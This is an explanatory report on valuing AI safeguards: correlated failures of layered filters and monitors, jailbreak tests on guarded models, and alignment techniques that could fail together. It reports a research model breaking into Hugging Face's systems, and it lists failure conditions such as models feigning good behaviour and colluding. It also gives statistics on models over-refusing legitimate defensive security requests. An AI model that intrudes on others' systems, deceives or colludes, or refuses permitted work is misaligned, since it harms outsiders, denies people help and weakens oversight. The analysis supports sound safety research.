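Safeguards need not become less effective over time, since developers also learn. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes AI safeguards as improving, though protection still varies between companies. An analyst who is unsure whether developers or attackers will learn faster can include this uncertainty in the two-level simulation. The outer loop draws a yearly rate of change along with the starting effectiveness, and the inner loop applies that rate each year. The band of loss curves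 then widens in later years.

Decline also reduces the value of each test. A perfect test of B is worth up to $0.5 million if the result holds for a year. If changes every three months made it uncertain again whether B worked, each test would be worth at most $125,000, even if the company could cancel B at any time. A test costing $200,000 would then no longer be worth buying.

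## How much do several safeguards add when they can fail together?

A company that doubts one safeguard can add a second to catch what the first misses. Multiplying their miss rates gives the share of harmful attempts that pass both only if the second safeguard stops attempts that got past the first as easily as it stops any others. Often it won't, because whatever made an attempt hard for the first safeguard to catch may also make it hard for the second. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attempts may therefore let more than 1% through.

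### The joint miss rate

When two safeguards face the same attempt, the chance that both miss it is:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two safeguards' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. ρ is 0 if the safeguards miss independently and 1 if they always miss the same attempts.

If two safeguards each miss 10% of attempts, both miss 1% of attempts when their failures are independent and 5.5% when their failures have a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, the first safeguard lowers the share of attempts that succeed from 100% to 10%. The second lowers it by another 9 percentage points if failures are independent, but by only half as much, 4.5 points, at a correlation of 0.5.

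The weaker of two safeguards can add nothing even when the correlation between their misses looks low. If one misses 1% of attempts and the other misses 10%, that correlation can't exceed about 0.3. At that maximum, every attempt that gets past the better safeguard also gets past the weaker one.

When the correlation between two safeguards' failures is unknown, the only guaranteed upper bound on their joint miss rate is the lower of their separate miss rates, because an attempt must get past the better safeguard to get past both. Eslamimehr (2026) proves this in *SAGE*, a design for layered AI safeguards. If each safeguard misses 10% of attempts, the bound is also 10%, so adding the second has no guaranteed benefit.

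The correlation between two safeguards' failures can determine whether the second is worth its price. Suppose the company already has safeguard B, which misses 60% of catastrophes, and is considering safeguard C, which has the same miss rate and also costs $1 million a year. If their failures are independent, 36% of catastrophes get past both, so C prevents another 24%, worth $1.2 million a year. At a correlation of 0.5, 48% get past both, and C is worth $0.6 million a year. C pays for itself only if the correlation is below about 0.17.

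### Common causes

Backup equipment in nuclear plants can also fail together, because two pumps may share a design flaw, a maintenance crew or a room that floods. In risk assessments of these plants, such common causes have been the main reason that backup systems are unavailable when needed.

The simplest way to include them is the beta-factor model. It assigns a share β of each component's failures to a common cause and treats the rest as independent. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a software manual, the model assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs, and it neglects independent failures that happen to coincide. If an analyst adds those back, the joint miss rate for n safeguards that each miss a share p is roughly:

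joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If each safeguard misses 10% of attempts and half of those misses are due to the common cause, two safeguards together miss 5.25% of attempts and three miss 5.01%. Adding more safeguards cannot bring the miss rate below 5%.

The model is crude because it treats a cause that disables two pumps out of four as if it disabled all four. According to NRC guidance on common-cause modelling, uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for shared failures. Analysts who do so will undervalue backup equipment, and may divert money from a second safeguard that would have worked.

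Eslamimehr gives a version for safeguards with different miss rates. Let γ be the highest plausible probability of a shared breakdown, and suppose the safeguards miss independently at other times:

joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the probability of a shared breakdown, γ, is 1% and each safeguard otherwise misses 10%, the bound on the joint miss rate is about 2% for two safeguards, 1.1% for three and 1.01% for four. A developer that has to show a joint miss rate below 0.5% can't do so by adding more safeguards. It has to make the shared breakdown less likely, for instance by using safeguards that don't depend on the same training data, underlying model or infrastructure. The actual joint miss rate may be lower than the bound, because some safeguards might still work during the breakdown.

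### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped to avoid common causes of failure by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. The versions would run side by side and vote on the answer, so a mistake in one would be outvoted. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

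Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the worst gave a wrong answer on less than 1% of inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of those inputs. Programs from both universities failed together, so the overlap was not due to students at one university learning the same habits.

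Some of the shared mistakes were simple. The program had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, which can happen in two ways, and more than one student forgot the second. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded that running several versions may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, but not that it is useless.

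Programs can fail together without sharing a mistake if some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a model of this by Eckhardt and Lee to AI systems that write and check software. Let m₁(x) and m₂(x) be the chances that two safeguards miss a particular attempt x. If chance alone decides the two results once x is fixed, then across all attempts:

joint miss rate = average of m₁ × average of m₂ + covariance of m₁ and m₂

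The covariance is positive when attempts that are hard for one safeguard are also hard for the other. Suppose one attempt in ten is hard, and each safeguard misses 91% of hard attempts and 1% of easy ones. Each then misses 10% of all attempts, and both miss 8.3%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.81.

The same formula shows that two safeguards can miss fewer attacks together than they would if they failed independently. Suppose two kinds of attack are equally common. One safeguard misses 19% of the first kind and 1% of the second, and the other does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.19%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. A buyer should therefore look for a second safeguard that is strong where the first is weak, even if its overall miss rate is no better.

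AI has revived interest in these experiments. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made it much cheaper to produce many versions of a program. Ghanem cites two 2026 studies that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and found substantial shared failure. Ghanem also cites Goel and colleagues' finding that the errors of different language models become more correlated as the models become more capable. If so, replacing an AI monitor with a stronger one that misses less could still improve a set of similar monitors by less than expected.

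### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured shared failure among AI safeguards directly. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older model whose weights anyone can download, and repeated the experiment with another, Llama-2-7b-chat. The safeguards included a "guard model" (a separate AI model that judges requests and answers), two that read the protected model's internal activity, and an instruction encouraging that model to refuse. Attackers tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests.

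Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- how often attackers can get answers to the same requests past two safeguards, using an attack tailored to each
- how often two safeguards miss the same input, which is what the joint-miss formula requires
- how often attackers succeed against all the safeguards together

None of these determines the others. For example, attackers might get the same harmful answer past each of two safeguards, but only with inputs that the other would have caught.

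For the first quantity, the 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the undefended model repeatedly, the results of two attacks had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was distinguishable from that level. The largest excess was 0.026, while the three comparisons behind the 0.62 differed from one another by up to 0.094. Most of the agreement came from some requests being easier than others to get answered. The safeguards aren't independent, since independent ones would have a correlation near zero, but the experiment can't trace their shared failures to the way they work.

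The second quantity depended mostly on whether the safeguards did anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all seven the same 800 attack inputs, and four of them almost always passed along the model's own answer. Two blocked nothing, so their correlation was 1. An analyst who saw only that figure might look for a hidden common flaw, but the simpler explanation is that both safeguards were useless against these attacks.

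For the third quantity, they attacked the whole set of safeguards directly and compared the result with an estimate from separate tests of each one. The estimate counted a request as answered only if attackers had beaten every safeguard on it. The guard model stopped so many requests that the full set of seven let through only about 2%, too little for a useful comparison. Without the guard model, the estimated success rate was 47%, but the direct attack succeeded on 57% of requests. The best of the remaining six safeguards let through 65% by itself, so the other five lowered the rate by 7 percentage points instead of the estimated 17.

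Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but random variation between attack runs could explain much of it. Two attacks on the undefended model that each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67%. Counting only the requests that succeeded in both runs would therefore understate the success rate by 7 points even with no safeguards present. Alotaibi and Ahmed found gaps of 7 to 9 points for the four pairs of safeguards they tested this way. Whatever the cause, adding up separate tests makes a set of safeguards look stronger than it is.

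Interaction between the safeguards better explains the results on harmless requests. Based on the separate tests, the seven safeguards together should have refused 60% of these requests, but they refused 83%, including 23 requests out of 100 that no safeguard had refused when tested alone. These false refusals are a drawback that the joint miss rate does not measure.

The results also depended on the attacker. The guard model let through 3% of attempts in one kind of attack and 19% in another, even though the second used about a thirtieth as many tries. A correlation measured against one kind of attacker may not hold for another.

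### Safeguards too strong to measure

In the first attack, the guard model's correlations with the other safeguards were between 0.01 and 0.11. This is not good evidence that it fails independently, because it missed so little that there were hardly any failures to compare. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe this as an open problem, because their method is least informative about the strong safeguards a developer would most want to rely on.

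More testing improves the estimate of the joint miss rate only slowly. Suppose two safeguards each miss one attempt in 1,000. Their joint miss rate is one in a million if they are independent, and about one in 2,000 if their correlation is 0.5. Even at that correlation, a test of 1,000 attempts would have about a 60% chance of producing no joint misses. The developer could then conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the joint miss rate was below about 0.3%, which is a looser limit than the 0.1% already known from the separate miss rates.

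For such safeguards, a developer has to rely partly on knowledge of how they work. If two filters use the same underlying model, assuming that many of their misses share a cause would be safer than treating the lack of observed joint misses as evidence that they fail independently.

### Rules and AI judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied checks on AI agents, which can take actions such as deleting a database. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text of a proposed action. The others were AI models acting as judges. Yang tested the checks on 560 actions that should be blocked.

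| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Observed joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge missed different actions about as often as independent checks would. The two judges' misses had a correlation of about 0.43 under the joint-miss formula. A judge from a third company shared about as many misses with these two as they shared with each other, so choosing judges from different companies didn't make their misses independent.

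Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

Two safeguards that each miss 10% of cases, and both miss 5.5%, provide as much protection as 1.26 independent layers. If a request for human review counts as a miss, Yang's pairs of judges provided 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules combined with one judge provided 1.9 to 2.1.

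A safeguard's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to other safeguards. For each possible set of three judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but a fourth check caught. Across the four sets, the rules added 86 catches and a fourth judge added 22. If a request for human review counts as a catch, the rules added 31 and a fourth judge added 21. Yang also extended the rules to cover cloud computing, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The extension added no catches to any of the sets, because the judges had already caught everything new that it caught.

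These results come from fixed examples that nobody adapted to the checks. An attacker who knew the rules could write a dangerous action that none of them matched, and might then have only the judge to defeat. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in an area they were not written for. On a collection of risky commands from another research team, the rules and judges shared many more misses, about midway between independence and complete overlap. Yang's comparison is therefore good evidence for combining different kinds of check against ordinary mistakes by AI agents, but much weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, which Alotaibi and Ahmed tested.

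### Conditions that could defeat several alignment techniques

Developers also combine alignment techniques, which are methods meant to make an AI system behave as people intend. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how much the risk of total failure depends on correlation. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail together is one in 10 billion if their failures are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

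Nobody can measure these correlations for AI systems that don't exist yet, so Dung and Mai reasoned about which conditions could defeat each technique. Three of the seven techniques they considered train a model using human ratings, ratings by another AI, or supervision by a weaker model. The other four are debates between AI systems, changes to a model's internal representations, a proposed AI that answers questions without pursuing goals ("Scientist AI"), and a method in which people split hard tasks into parts for AI helpers ("iterated amplification").

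| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | 6 | 0 |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | 4 | 1 |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
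| AI systems collude | 3 | 1 |
| Developers won't accept the technique's cost | 2 | 1 |

Training on human ratings is vulnerable to five of these conditions, and training on AI ratings is vulnerable to the same five plus collusion. Using both therefore offers little protection against those five. Debate and changes to internal representations share only one vulnerability, the first condition in the table, so Dung and Mai consider them a promising pair if developers can make them work together.

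The table can't supply a value for ρ. Dung and Mai count a condition if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques could share a condition and still rarely fail together. They also don't estimate how likely each condition is. Some of the judgements are also inconsistent within the paper. In discussing iterated amplification, Dung and Mai warn that the AI helpers might deceive people or collude, but their summary table lists the method as safe from both.

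Their advice on priorities is still sound. They argue that research should often favour a technique with unusual failure conditions over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. For example, if a developer already has a safeguard that misses 10% of attempts, adding another with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.5 lowers the joint miss rate to 5.5%, according to the joint-miss formula. Adding an independent safeguard that misses 40% of attempts lowers it further, to 4%.

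### Dividing the credit

Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attempts, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, together stop 94.5% of attempts. Whichever the company buys first stops 90%, and the second adds 4.5 percentage points. The safeguards are equally good, so the difference reflects only the order of purchase.

The Shapley value averages each safeguard's contribution over every order in which the safeguards could be added. Here each of the two safeguards contributes 90 points when added first and 4.5 when added second, so each gets (90 + 4.5) ÷ 2, or 47.25 points. The shares always add up to the total, so the method is useful for splitting a bill between departments that use the same safeguards. SaferAI used it to divide the extra harm from AI among its causes.

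The Shapley value is a poor guide to which safeguards to buy. At a correlation of 0.5, safeguards B and C together avoid $2.6 million in losses a year, and each gets a Shapley value of $1.3 million. Each costs $1 million, so both seem to earn a 30% return. But B alone avoids $2 million, so adding C avoids only $0.6 million more and leaves the company $0.4 million a year worse off.

Shapley values can also mislead a company that is deciding what to cut. Suppose it has two AI monitors whose misses have a correlation of 0.5, and a set of rules that misses independently of both. Each of the three has a miss rate of 10%, and together they miss 0.55% of attempts. The Shapley value is about 34.7 percentage points for the rules and 32.4 for each monitor, so they look almost equally important. But dropping the rules would raise the joint miss rate to 5.5%, while dropping one monitor would raise it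 only to 1%.

### Choosing a whole set

A safeguard's value depends on what else is in place, so the company has to compare whole sets of safeguards. Suppose it can also buy safeguard D, which prevents 30% of catastrophes, costs $0.8 million a year and fails independently of B and C. The correlation between B and C is still 0.5. Bought alone, B and C each have a return on control of 100%, and D has one of 87.5%.

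| Set | Catastrophes prevented | Expected loss avoided | Yearly cost | Net benefit | Expected shortfall, worst 5% of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40% | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $61.9 million |
| B and C | 52% | $2.6 million | $2.0 million | $0.6 million | $49.9 million |
| B and D | 58% | $2.9 million | $1.8 million | $1.1 million | $43.9 million |
| B, C and D | 66.4% | $3.32 million | $2.8 million | $0.52 million | $35.5 million |

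If a company with $2 million to spend ranked the safeguards by their separate returns, it would buy B and C, and would do worse than if it had bought B alone. The best set is B and D, even though D has the lowest return by itself. The separate savings of all three add up to $5.5 million a year, which is impossible because catastrophes cost the company an average of only $5 million a year.

Giving weight to tail loss makes more safeguards worth buying, but not necessarily in the order of their separate returns. With the weight of 0.0475 taken from European insurance rules, B and D are still the best set. Buying all three is best only when the weight is above about 0.07.

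To simulate a set of safeguards, the computer first draws the conditions the safeguards share, such as how hard an attempt is to detect or whether they have a common weakness. It then draws each safeguard's result under those conditions and records a loss only if every safeguard misses the attempt. It should draw a weakness that lasts all year once for that year, and use the same draws for every set. Ten safeguards make 1,024 possible sets, few enough to simulate them all.

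For three or more safeguards, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together. If three safeguards each miss half of all attempts and every pair is independent, all three could miss together on anywhere from 0% to 25% of attempts. The simulation therefore needs a model of why the safeguards fail together, and the best check on that model is to test the whole set directly.

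The company's choice of B and D also depends on D failing independently of B. If the correlation between their failures were above about 0.09, D would avoid less additional loss than it costs, and B alone would be better. A test with 560 attempts, the number of dangerous actions in Yang's study, would measure the correlation only to within about 0.08, so it could barely distinguish a correlation of zero from one of 0.09. For a company that used the 0.0475 weight on tail loss, D would be worth adding at any correlation up to about 0.44.

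## Which losses, costs and safeguards does the calculation miss?

The company chose B and D based on what a catastrophe would cost it. If a catastrophe would also hurt people outside the company, the curve omits their losses, and simulating more years won't add them. The calculation also leaves out unpriced costs, unmodelled reactions and unforeseen events. Several of these omissions change which safeguard ranks first.

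### Losses to other people

Suppose the $500 million catastrophe also does $20 billion of harm to outsiders, while the $2 million incident hurts only the company. Safeguard B lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points, which reduces expected losses by $2 million a year for the company and $80 million a year for outsiders.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $0.2 million | $1 million |
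| Loss avoided for the company | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Harm avoided for others | $0 | $80 million |
| Return counting only the company | 150% | 100% |
| Return counting everyone | 150% | 8,100% |

The company ranks A first, but society would rank B first. B overtakes A once a catastrophe does more than $125 million of harm to outsiders, so the rankings would still differ if the $20 billion figure were far too high. The omission also affects whether the company buys a safeguard. If B cost $10 million a year, the company would lose $8 million by buying it, but society as a whole would gain $72 million.

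*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how an AI developer should release a powerful model. In it, a private developer maximises its profit minus a share, χ, of the harm its choice causes, while a planner acting for society would count all of the harm. For the company in the example, χ is about 2.4%, because it bears $500 million of a $20.5 billion total loss.

The losses can fall on someone else, as an incident in July 2026 shows. According to Commey, OpenAI was testing an internal research model with reduced safeguards when the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. A curve of OpenAI's own losses would reflect this harm only through any compensation OpenAI had to pay and any damage to its reputation.

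### Liability and insurance as partial remedies

If courts made the company pay for all the harm it caused, and it could pay, its private curve would match the social one. But suppose the company is worth $1 billion and the catastrophe costs it $500 million directly, leaving only $500 million for the victims. Liability then raises B's value to the company from $2 million to $4 million a year, which still leaves out the other $78 million of avoided harm.

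Limited liability also distorts the choice between kinds of safeguard. A measure that cuts the harm to outsiders from $20 billion to $10 billion might save society $100 million a year on average. The company would gain nothing from it, because it would lose everything it owns in either case. The company therefore has some reason to make catastrophes rarer but none to make the largest ones smaller.

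Insurance can increase the amount a company is able to pay. An insurer covering the $20 billion would expect to pay out $200 million a year without B and $120 million with it. If it lowered the premium by the difference, the company would save $80 million by buying B, the same amount that outsiders gain. But if the insurer charged the same premium either way, insurance would weaken the company's incentive to take care, an effect economists call "moral hazard". The company would no longer risk its remaining $500 million, so B's value to it would fall from $4 million back to $2 million.

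*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for an AI insurer, though the company did not fund the research. He finds the most potential for regulation by insurance in catastrophes that hurt people other than a firm's customers, since customers can punish a dangerous product by leaving. He estimates that commercial cover for one company is limited to about $20 billion, and notes that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

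Trout concluded that limited liability was not the main problem for AI developers, though he had expected it to be. The largest technology companies could survive a $20 billion claim, although many start-ups could not. Other distortions seemed more important to him. Developers race for market share, rivals benefit from safety research without paying for it, and a disaster at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation. He therefore favours a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly, so that each has a stake in how carefully the others behave.

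In the present market, insurers are withdrawing from AI risks, according to Allen's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing to go public that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) that insurance did not fully cover even the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a loss far smaller than a severe incident could cause.

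Insurers also need the missing figures. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law article, points out that an insurer can't rationally offer cover if it can't assess the probability or size of the losses. It predicts that documented safety practices will supply some of this information, as they did for cyber insurance. For uninsurable harm, Trout suggests that the government charge developers a risk-based premium. This would work as a tax on danger, so a company that bought B would pay less.

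### Refusals and delay

A safeguard's price rarely includes the costs it imposes on the people it hinders. In the earlier hypothetical example of misuse, the safeguards on an AI assistant cost $5 million a year and avoided $25 million of harm, for a return of 400%. If they also refused 100,000 legitimate requests a year, at an average cost to the user of $50 each, that would add $5 million to the cost and lower the return to 150%. The safeguards would no longer be worthwhile if the average refusal cost more than $200.

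An average can hide the few refusals that do the most damage. If 10 of 100,000 refused requests came from people fighting off an attack, and each of those refusals did $1 million of damage, the 10 would cost $10 million, twice as much as all the others together.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff tried to analyse an intrusion with leading commercial models. They had to submit real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Clem Delangue, the chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. His business depends on freely downloadable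 models, so he has an interest in this argument. But the company's disclosure says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

Hugging Face lost some time to the refusals, but not the whole analysis, because a substitute model was available. Commey notes that nobody measured the delay. A smaller organisation without the hardware to run such a model could have lost much more.

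*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused 43.8% of defenders' requests for help with making systems more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. The models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" 2.72 times as often as neutral ones. They also refused more often when users explained that they had permission, perhaps because the models treated the explanation as a trick. These rates cover only the models and prompts in that study, so a developer would need to measure its own.

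To put a value on such refusals, a developer can start from the framework in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), which combines how much an answer would help a defender with how often legitimate users ask for it. The framework can also give more weight to technically complex requests, since a defender without specialist knowledge would struggle to find that help elsewhere.

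Safeguards can also block defensive uses of AI, and the lost benefit could be large enough to affect the estimates for cybercrime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* leaves defensive uses out of its estimate of $67.9 billion in added harm, but in a sensitivity test it assumes that they offset up to 75% of the harm from the two lowest tiers of attackers, or about $37 billion. If safety filters blocked a fifth of those defensive uses, about $7.4 billion a year in benefits would be lost, and the filters' value would fall from $28.6 billion to about $21 billion. Both the offset and the share blocked are assumptions, but leaving out the loss amounts to assuming that it is zero.

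A developer's accounts also leave out some of the losses from delay. They include the sales it loses by releasing a model late, but not what customers would have gained beyond the price they would have paid. Commey adds that restricting access can be profitable for a developer, because it protects subscription income and keeps users dependent. A developer that counts only its own gains and losses may therefore restrict access too much as well as too little.

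Some omissions make a safeguard look worse than it is. Kovrr's *Building a Security Budget Case With Return on Security Investment* (2026), a guide from a company that sells risk models, gives the example of better software tools that cost $63,000 over three years and avoid $78,000 of losses. The tools also save $12,000 on fixing defects. Counting that saving raises the return from 24% to 43%.

### How attackers and defenders respond

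The calculation usually holds attackers' behaviour fixed, but an attacker who meets a safeguard can go elsewhere. If half of the attackers stopped by an AI safeguard switch to another developer's model and succeed 80% as often there, the safeguard avoids only 60% of the harm calculated. In the invented misuse example, the harm avoided would fall from $25 million to $15 million.

Ordinary companies can shift attacks onto each other in the same way. Safeguard A prevents $0.5 million a year in losses for the company. If three in five of the prevented incidents hit another company instead, A reduces society's losses by only $0.2 million, which is what it costs.

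Attackers may also make fewer attempts when attacks become less profitable. If the number of attempts is proportional to the chance of success, a safeguard that halves that chance also halves the number of attempts, so it removes 75% of the harm rather than 50%. A backup system that halves the victim's loss without reducing the attacker's gain would remove only 50%. In a model with a fixed number of attempts, both safeguards would remove 50%.

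In a published exchange about SaferAI's cyberattack models, a critic argued that multiplying attackers, attempts, success rates and damage leaves out the most important considerations. Attacks increase when they are profitable, and become less profitable as victims spend more on defence and the easiest targets run out. Governments might also step in if damage grew very large. The critic thought that asking experts directly how much damage to expect would be more accurate, because they could take all of this into account.

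SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and agree on, and that an explicit model shows where the risk comes from, which an overall estimate does not. The critic was unimpressed by the agreement, because experts might agree on every input but disagree about the total, and the structure chosen by the model's builders would then conceal that disagreement. SaferAI accepted that holding behaviour fixed is probably the models' biggest drawback. The models could link the number of attacks to the profits, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of that link, and might do it badly.

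The critic has the better argument about estimating total harm, while SaferAI has the better argument about comparing steps in an attack. Valuing a safeguard requires both, and an analyst can use each method to check the other. The analyst could ask experts to estimate the total harm with and without the safeguard, then compare the difference with the model's result. The cybercrime model implies that filters remove 42% of the added harm. If experts expected only 10%, the analyst would have reason to look for something missing from the calculation, such as attackers switching to another AI model. SaferAI hopes to use direct estimates in a similar way, which it previously lacked the time and money to do.

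Commey's model includes some of these responses. It separates skilled attackers, opportunists and defenders, and estimates how long each would need to find a substitute if a developer restricted its model. With its illustrative inputs, skilled attackers would take about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. After a year of restriction, 61% of skilled attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. Restriction would therefore hold back defenders more than the skilled attackers it was mainly meant to stop.

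This doesn't make unrestricted release the better choice. Opportunists rarely find substitutes, so release would give them almost the whole benefit of the model. Nobody has measured how often different users find substitutes. Commey cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which the best downloadable models matched commercial ones released four to seven months earlier, but a particular attacker or hospital may not be able to use a substitute as soon as it appears.

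### Events the model leaves out

A safeguard against an event that isn't in the simulation has a calculated value of zero. The calculation therefore favours narrow measures, whose effects analysts can link to a simulated event, over general ones such as monitoring, staged release or the ability to shut a system down.

Suppose the company can buy safeguard E, an emergency shutdown that costs $1.2 million a year and stops 20% of catastrophes of every kind. The model includes only one kind, which costs an average of $5 million a year, so E seems to avoid $1 million in losses, less than it costs. B, which works only against that kind, has a net benefit of $1 million. But if catastrophes missing from the model cost the company another $6 million a year, E avoids $2.2 million and has the same net benefit as B, and if they cost more than that, E is better.

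E would match B if total catastrophe risk were 2.2 times the modelled risk. This is plausible, because some early rockets had a total risk several times the risk from known causes. If the company's ratio were three, E's net benefit would be $1.8 million, and B's would still be $1 million.

An analyst can correct for this by adding an "other catastrophes" row to the model, with a frequency taken from such records, and crediting each safeguard with its estimated effect on that row. But a seller can claim that almost any safeguard helps against unforeseen catastrophes. A company could test the claim by staging emergencies that the people running the safeguard haven't seen in advance. If an emergency shutdown works in only one of ten surprise drills, a claim that it cuts losses from other catastrophes by 20% looks doubtful.

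Kovrr's guide lists two other kinds of measure for which return figures work badly. One is record-keeping, which mostly helps other safeguards. The other is measures that narrow the range of possible losses without lowering the average, so their expected benefit is zero even if they prevent ruin. Kovrr suggests justifying both kinds separately instead of ranking them with other safeguards. For the second kind, putting a weight on expected shortfall would also work.

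### Safeguards that buy information or time

Monitoring and staged release may prevent little harm themselves, but they give people a chance to change their minds. Suppose the company plans a product that would earn $40 million over its life. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would cause the $500 million catastrophe and leave no earnings. The company could launch the product now, abandon it, or spend $5 million on a limited release that would reveal the flaw, if there is one, 80% of the time without causing the catastrophe.

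- Launching now is worth 90% × $40 million − 10% × $500 million, or −$14 million on average.
- Abandoning the product is worth nothing.
- A limited release, followed by a full launch whatever happens, is worth −$19 million.
- A limited release, followed by a full launch only if no flaw appears, is worth $21 million.

The last two differ by $40 million because in 8% of cases the company finds the flaw and avoids a $500 million loss. Economists call the value of being able to respond to new information "option value". A simulation that fixes every decision at the start would omit this value and show the limited release only as a $5 million expense.

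To include a limited release in the calculation, the analyst adds a decision point to each simulated history. The computer draws whether the flaw exists, draws what the limited release reveals, and then applies a rule such as "cancel if a flaw appears". The rule may use only what the company would know at that time. The simulation should also include false alarms. If the limited release also led the company to cancel 10% of sound products, the release's value would fall from $21 million to $17.4 million.

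The option to cancel is worth nothing if managers under commercial pressure would launch even after finding a flaw. In that case the limited release is worth −$19 million, which is worse than launching at once. An analyst should therefore ask who has the authority to cancel, and whether that person has ever done so.

Time can also help without any new decision, if defenders use it. Commey considers a plan in which selected defenders get a model first and everyone else gets it after a delay, τ. The head start works only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do so at an average rate of μ a year and attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, the chance of success is:

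chance of a useful head start = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose defenders need three months on average (μ = 4) and attackers need 1.05 years (λ = 0.95). A six-month head start succeeds 74% of the time and a twelve-month one 80%. If success would avoid $100 million of harm, the first six months are worth $74 million and the next six add only about $6 million. If attackers also needed only three months on average, neither head start would succeed more than half the time.

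Commey therefore recommends tying such a delay to milestones like tested repairs instead of to a date alone. The developer in this model commits to its plan at the outset, so the result doesn't account for anything it might learn during the delay. That omission matters most for irreversible decisions, such as letting people download a model. The developer can't recall those copies, whereas it could withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers.

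### Who supplies the estimates?

The people who know a safeguard best often have a reason to exaggerate its effect, because they built it, sell it or want to release the product that uses it. Even a small exaggeration can change a ranking. If B's seller says that it prevents 60% of catastrophes instead of 40%, its calculated return rises from 100% to 200% and passes A's 150%. Since nobody sees the catastrophes that B prevents, the company may never discover the error.

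AI developers also set many of the tests they must pass. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* observes that developers often rely on private tests, so outsiders have trouble telling whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. If one developer adopts a weaker threshold, the others face pressure to match it.

Kovrr's guide tells security managers that a modest return persuades a finance department better than one of several hundred percent, which invites questions about the model. That may well be true, but it gives an estimator a reason to lower an honest high figure. The guide also advises managers to promise to measure the loss again after buying a safeguard. This is useful if the second measurement uses new evidence, such as tests or incident records. If the manager only reruns the model with the safeguard switched on, the predicted saving will appear whether or not the safeguard works.

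When a company picks the safeguard with the highest estimated benefit, that estimate tends to be too high, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose ten safeguards would each prevent $2 million in losses a year, and each estimate has a typical error of $0.5 million in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will be about $2.8 million on average, so the chosen safeguard will usually prevent less loss than estimated. An analyst can reduce this error by moving every estimate towards the group average, with the least certain ones moving furthest.

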